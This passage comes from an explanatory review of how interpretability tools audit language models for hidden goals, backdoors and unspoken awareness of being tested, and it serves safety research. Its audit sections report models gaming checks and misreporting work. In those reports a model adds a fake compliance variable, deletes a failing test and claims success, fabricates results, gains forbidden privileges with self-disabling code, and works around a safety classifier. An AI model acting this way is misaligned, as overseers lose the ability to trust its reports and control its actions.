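With twenty words and the same two rates, the average would be 69.2%. Adding unrelated secrets to the test raises the oracle's average, although it still misses its own target's secret just as often. A developer who trains an oracle on a suspect model is relying on it to find that model's own secret, and the average obscures how well it does that. They could measure this by planting a known secret in a copy of the suspect, training the oracle on that copy, and scoring that secret separately.

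Shenoy and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different method. Their adapter got models to report two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviour was present throughout that training. Without the adapter, the models in the second case reported the behaviours in 0% of answers.

Autoencoders might have blind spots for a related reason. If an aim adds the same vector to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add that vector every time, so mentioning the aim in the verbalizer's description doesn't improve the reconstruction. This doesn't always happen, since the autoencoder for the dishonest Claude Haiku 3.5 did describe the idea behind the model's habits. But it mentioned reward-model flaws most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, so the idea probably wasn't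 equally present everywhere. An aim that affects everything a model does could be harder to find.

### Information that a model can't put into words

Even an explainer with no blind spot can report only what it can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' worry about backdoor triggers was speculative, but an experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that the problem can affect self-reports.

Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. With the adapter attached, seven of the nine revealed at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher that triggered this behaviour. They point out that the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning never taught the models to produce them.

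A developer might not need to know the trigger, because knowing that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests is enough to justify an investigation. An aim would be a bigger problem if the model could describe neither the aim nor its effects.

### Are planted goals like natural ones?

In all of these tests, researchers planted the secrets or behaviours, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

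In their most realistic method, they changed part of the data used in the model's original chat training instead of fine-tuning the finished model. They also made *distilled* models by training a new model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. An AI investigator then tried to identify each quirk from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
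|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Built into the original chat training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a directly trained model | 16.3% |

The models behaved similarly, but the quirk was about four times as easy to find in the average directly trained model as in the realistic ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves extra traces in the model, and that a distilled model doesn't pick up those traces because it learns from more natural answers. Mixing in unrelated data, a common attempt at realism, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

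The quirks were harmless and the models very small, so the exact figures probably won't apply to a large model with a concealed goal. Larger models might represent their aims more clearly. But the experiment shows that a decoder's accuracy on planted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers planted them, even when the resulting behaviour looks the same.

### What would a perfect score show?

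Suppose a developer tests an explainer on 60 models with planted goals and it finds every one. Let $p$ be the true miss rate. The chance of 60 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$, and setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If the explainer misses none of the goals in 60 models, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 5% of such goals, because a higher miss rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. One miss would raise the limit to 7.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need about 300 models and no misses.

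The calculation assumes that the 60 results are independent. If the models share only a few goals, and whether the explainer succeeds depends mostly on the goal, the test contains much less information. In the extreme case, every model with the same goal gives the same result, and only the number of different goals counts:

| Different goals, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
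| 14 | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% |

Szablewski and colleagues' 61 directly trained models cover three quirks, and AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 behaviours. The number of independent tests in each set is somewhere between the number of behaviours and the number of models, because the training method matters as well as the goal.

The limit also applies only to goals drawn from the same population as the planted ones. If 54 of the 60 models got their goals from ordinary fine-tuning and six from a more realistic method, the perfect score is weak evidence about the realistic kind, because six successes in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. A developer could get better evidence by planting more goals in realistic ways and reporting each group separately. For goals that nobody intended a model to acquire, the developer has no known cases to sample, so they have to argue that the planted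 goals are similar enough.

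## What have developers' audits of their own models found?

Nobody plants goals in released models, so auditors have no known answer to check an explanation against. Developers can still use explanations to investigate particular episodes and then look for other evidence. Most of the detailed published examples come from Anthropic, beginning with its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

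Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. An autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating one user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training examples that could explain the behavior.

The descriptions were probably more than guesses from the text. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", which might make any reader think of Russia, appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

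The faulty examples fit this pattern well, but only retraining the model without them would prove that they caused it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the same cause from a short description of the behaviour. But such a description couldn't have shown that the model had settled on a language so early.

In another case, the researchers checked the descriptions against a second way of reading the model. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

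The descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

To check this account, they made an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each dictionary feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 492 when the model answered. This supports the claim that the model had its own answer ready, but it doesn't test whether the model meant to deceive. The only evidence on that point is that earlier descriptions didn't mention deception, and descriptions can leave things out.

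### Cheating and covering up

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with that model, describes more worrying episodes. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros, Python and scripts. It used macros anyway and defined a useless variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about grading, but descriptions of its activations at that line called the variable a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

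A reader of the script can see that the label is false and might suspect that the model wrote it to fool a checker. The descriptions make that suspicion more credible, but Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader caused the model to add the variable. One test would be to steer the model with an edited description, as in the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty", and see whether it still adds the variable.

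In another task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. About 10% of the tokens had descriptions that mentioned grading, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". Dictionary features for knowingly breaking rules were active, but no features for awareness of a grader were.

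Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions because there were so many of them, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned the right feature. That is plausible, but according to the system prompt, most of the model's reward came from making the tests pass. The verbalizer could have recovered this sentence from the activations and mentioned grading repeatedly, even if the model was not thinking about grading when it deleted the file.

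The most serious episode involved an earlier version of the model, which lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The descriptions called it a "cleanup to avoid detection", and dictionary features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active. This agreement makes the harmless explanation less likely. But code that gains forbidden access and then disables itself looks like malware whatever its author intends, and both results could reflect that resemblance. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

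The two methods can also suggest different motives. A safety classifier once stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script, so the model left the setting out but added a way for the user to switch it on later. Dictionary features for secrecy and evasion were active, while the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. But a verbalizer that starts from a version of the same model might share the model's tendency to find such workarounds reasonable.

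Even from an accurate report that a model represents its action as wrong, a developer can't tell whether that representation is encouraging the action or restraining it. In another session, the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. It searched less when Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model never considered the idea. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common.

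### Does the model suspect a test?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Developers commonly measure how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but this rate can fall either because the model recognises fewer tests or because it mentions fewer of the ones it recognises.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When testers asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

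Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6's activations. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him or her. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

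Nobody can observe what the model believes, so there is no ground truth to compare this with. The researchers instead turned the descriptions into a measure and checked whether it changed as expected:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. Describe the activation at each token.
3. Have a judge, another language model, decide whether each description refers to a test or benchmark.
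4. Count the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions does.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. This shows that the judge classifies descriptions well, but not that the descriptions are true.

They then compared conditions in which the model should be more or less likely to suspect a test:

| Comparison | Change in measured awareness | Another possible explanation |
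|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of real coding sessions | The verbalizer recognises text that looks like a test |
| Steering towards and against awareness | Rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations | The verbalizer detects the added vector |
| Original and more realistic prompts | Equal or lower with realistic prompts on all eleven evaluations | The verbalizer recognises text that looks like a test |

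For the first comparison, the judge flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score of 6% on an evaluation would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic reports much higher scores for some evaluations, including 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. The score was under 1% for Claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. On seven of the ten evaluations that scored above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in words.

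But a description can refer to a test without showing that the target suspects it is being tested. For example, the judge counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). The verbalizer could have recovered an exam question from the activation and recognised its style even if the target had not.

The comparison with realistic prompts has the same weakness. For instance, the researchers had Claude rewrite a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. A separate Claude model that saw only the prompts often judged the new versions more realistic, so the difference can be detected from the text without looking at activations. Several of the changes in measured awareness were also within noise.

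Steering answers this objection better because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt that described a test and a matched prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted it at every layer. Measured awareness changed even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. But if the verbalizer read activations that contained the added vector, it may simply have reported that vector, as in a concept injection experiment. The results of subtracting the vector are more informative because they suggest that the descriptions already depended on something along that direction before steering.

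### Why 26% isn't a probability

A score of 26% doesn't mean that the model puts the chance of a test at 26%, or that it suspects a test 26% of the time. The score depends partly on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a share $p$ of the descriptions in a transcript refer to a test, and the researchers sample $n$ of them independently, then

$$P(\text{transcript counted as aware}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

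With $p = 0.5\%$, the result is 5% for 10 tokens, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200, although the model is the same.

The measured rate of test awareness also depends on whether turns or whole conversations are counted. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, whether spoken or not, while 28.7% of conversations showed some unspoken awareness. Neither figure is comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic read one fixed token at the start of each Mythos Preview turn.

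Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. If the sampling stays the same and the score falls after a rewrite, the rewrite probably made the model less suspicious. Comparing different evaluations is riskier, because awareness may show up throughout one response and in only a few words of another.

The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own words did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and remarks about a test made up only a small part of them. If 20 tokens in a 3,000-token response revealed the suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them less than 30% of the time.

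Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though, because when the model wrote that this might be a test, descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark didn't express awareness either. Such remarks are the closest these experiments come to a known answer, so this suggests that a low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

Agreement with other methods is also limited. Anthropic built a probe to detect Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the judgements based on descriptions, and Anthropic placed more trust in transcripts that both methods flagged. The weak correlation means that at least one method is a poor measure of awareness, but it doesn't show which.

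Researchers can also study whether awareness changes behaviour without using any descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that weakening three directions related to testing and monitoring made several kinds of bad behaviour more common, including deception and cooperation with misuse. Unrelated control directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had a smaller effect of the same kind. The steering also made the model's writing worse, so some of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself.

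### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth with a model organism. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents. These describe a fictitious family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still writing the sign.

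The model writes the sign much more often when told that it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it wrote the sign in 5.0% of answers when it wasn't told whether this was an evaluation, 94.3% when told that it was, and 0% when told that it wasn't.

The researchers then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the model would write the sign, using linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write. They built all three on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The median AUROC across four benchmarks, using the best version of each method at the most informative position, was 0.66 for the probes, 0.63 for the oracles and 0.72 for the lens. Guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, none of the methods did clearly better than guessing.

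Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so their results don't directly contradict those for Opus 4.6. The experiments on Opus 4.6 also differ in comparing averages over groups of transcripts, which a noisy measure can get right while being wrong about many individual cases. The model organism tests accuracy on individual cases, which an auditor needs when deciding whether to trust a particular test result.

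The sign is also an imperfect ground truth. The model wrote it in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in under 20% of answers on every safety benchmark. Across prompts, the sign correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions (0.42), but not with its remarks that someone might be testing its intentions (−0.09), which matter more in a test like the blackmail scenario. In two sets of tasks where the model acts as an agent, it rarely wrote the sign even when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. Some of the predictions may therefore have failed because the sign is a poor label, rather than because of the method.

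### From single episodes to routine checks

Anthropic described activations on a much larger scale when it audited Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and used a Claude-based judge to search the descriptions for reasoning about a grader. About 5% of episodes showed such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. A second judge found signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt did mention grading.

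Even a low rate of false alarms could produce the first figure. If one flagged description is enough to flag an episode, as in the experiments on Opus 4.6, and one description in a thousand wrongly mentions a grader, the formula above gives 4.9%. Other early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the verbalizer wasn't just inventing graders, but Anthropic doesn't trust the procedure to give precise rates. The true rate could also be higher, since most tokens went unread. Anthropic presents the result as a sign that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect this kind of thinking.

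Describing every token would take too much compute, so Anthropic also monitors training with dictionary features, which need less. It flags transcripts in which a feature for something like deception is unusually active, has Claude sort them, and reviews the most concerning ones by hand. It sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour.

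Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a more targeted procedure, also used earlier for Claude Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator receives a transcript that behavioural monitoring has flagged as concerning. It uses an autoencoder to look for places where the model's activations differ from what the model wrote or contain something its behaviour doesn't show. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and people review them.

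In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". The session had no tool for running code, so the claim was false. According to the descriptions, the model represented the result as invented, which would make the claim a knowing fabrication rather than a mistake. In another, the model gave good emotional support over many simulated months, while the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise. The conversation was part of an audit, and much later the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning that it might be a test.

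The investigator, the autoencoder and the model under study all belong to the same family, so they may share mistakes. False claims in the descriptions are also a particular problem because the investigator looks for differences between the descriptions and the text, and anything the verbalizer invents is such a difference. Human reviewers can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but they can't check an invented motive that way.

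Bazzani and Mossing say developers commonly use these autoencoders in audits before release, but both of their examples are from Anthropic. The usual published measure of test awareness is still how often a model mentions it in its reasoning, which OpenAI also reports.

The September procedure found ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model represented as important, and deciding on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic judged that none raised a significant misalignment concern. It presents this work as a check on the reliability of its wider alignment assessment, which also includes extensive behavioural tests. The procedure can't establish the model's goals by itself, because it starts from behaviour that already looks concerning. If a hidden aim had not yet affected the model's behaviour in a way monitoring could detect, the investigator would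 probably never have seen a relevant transcript.
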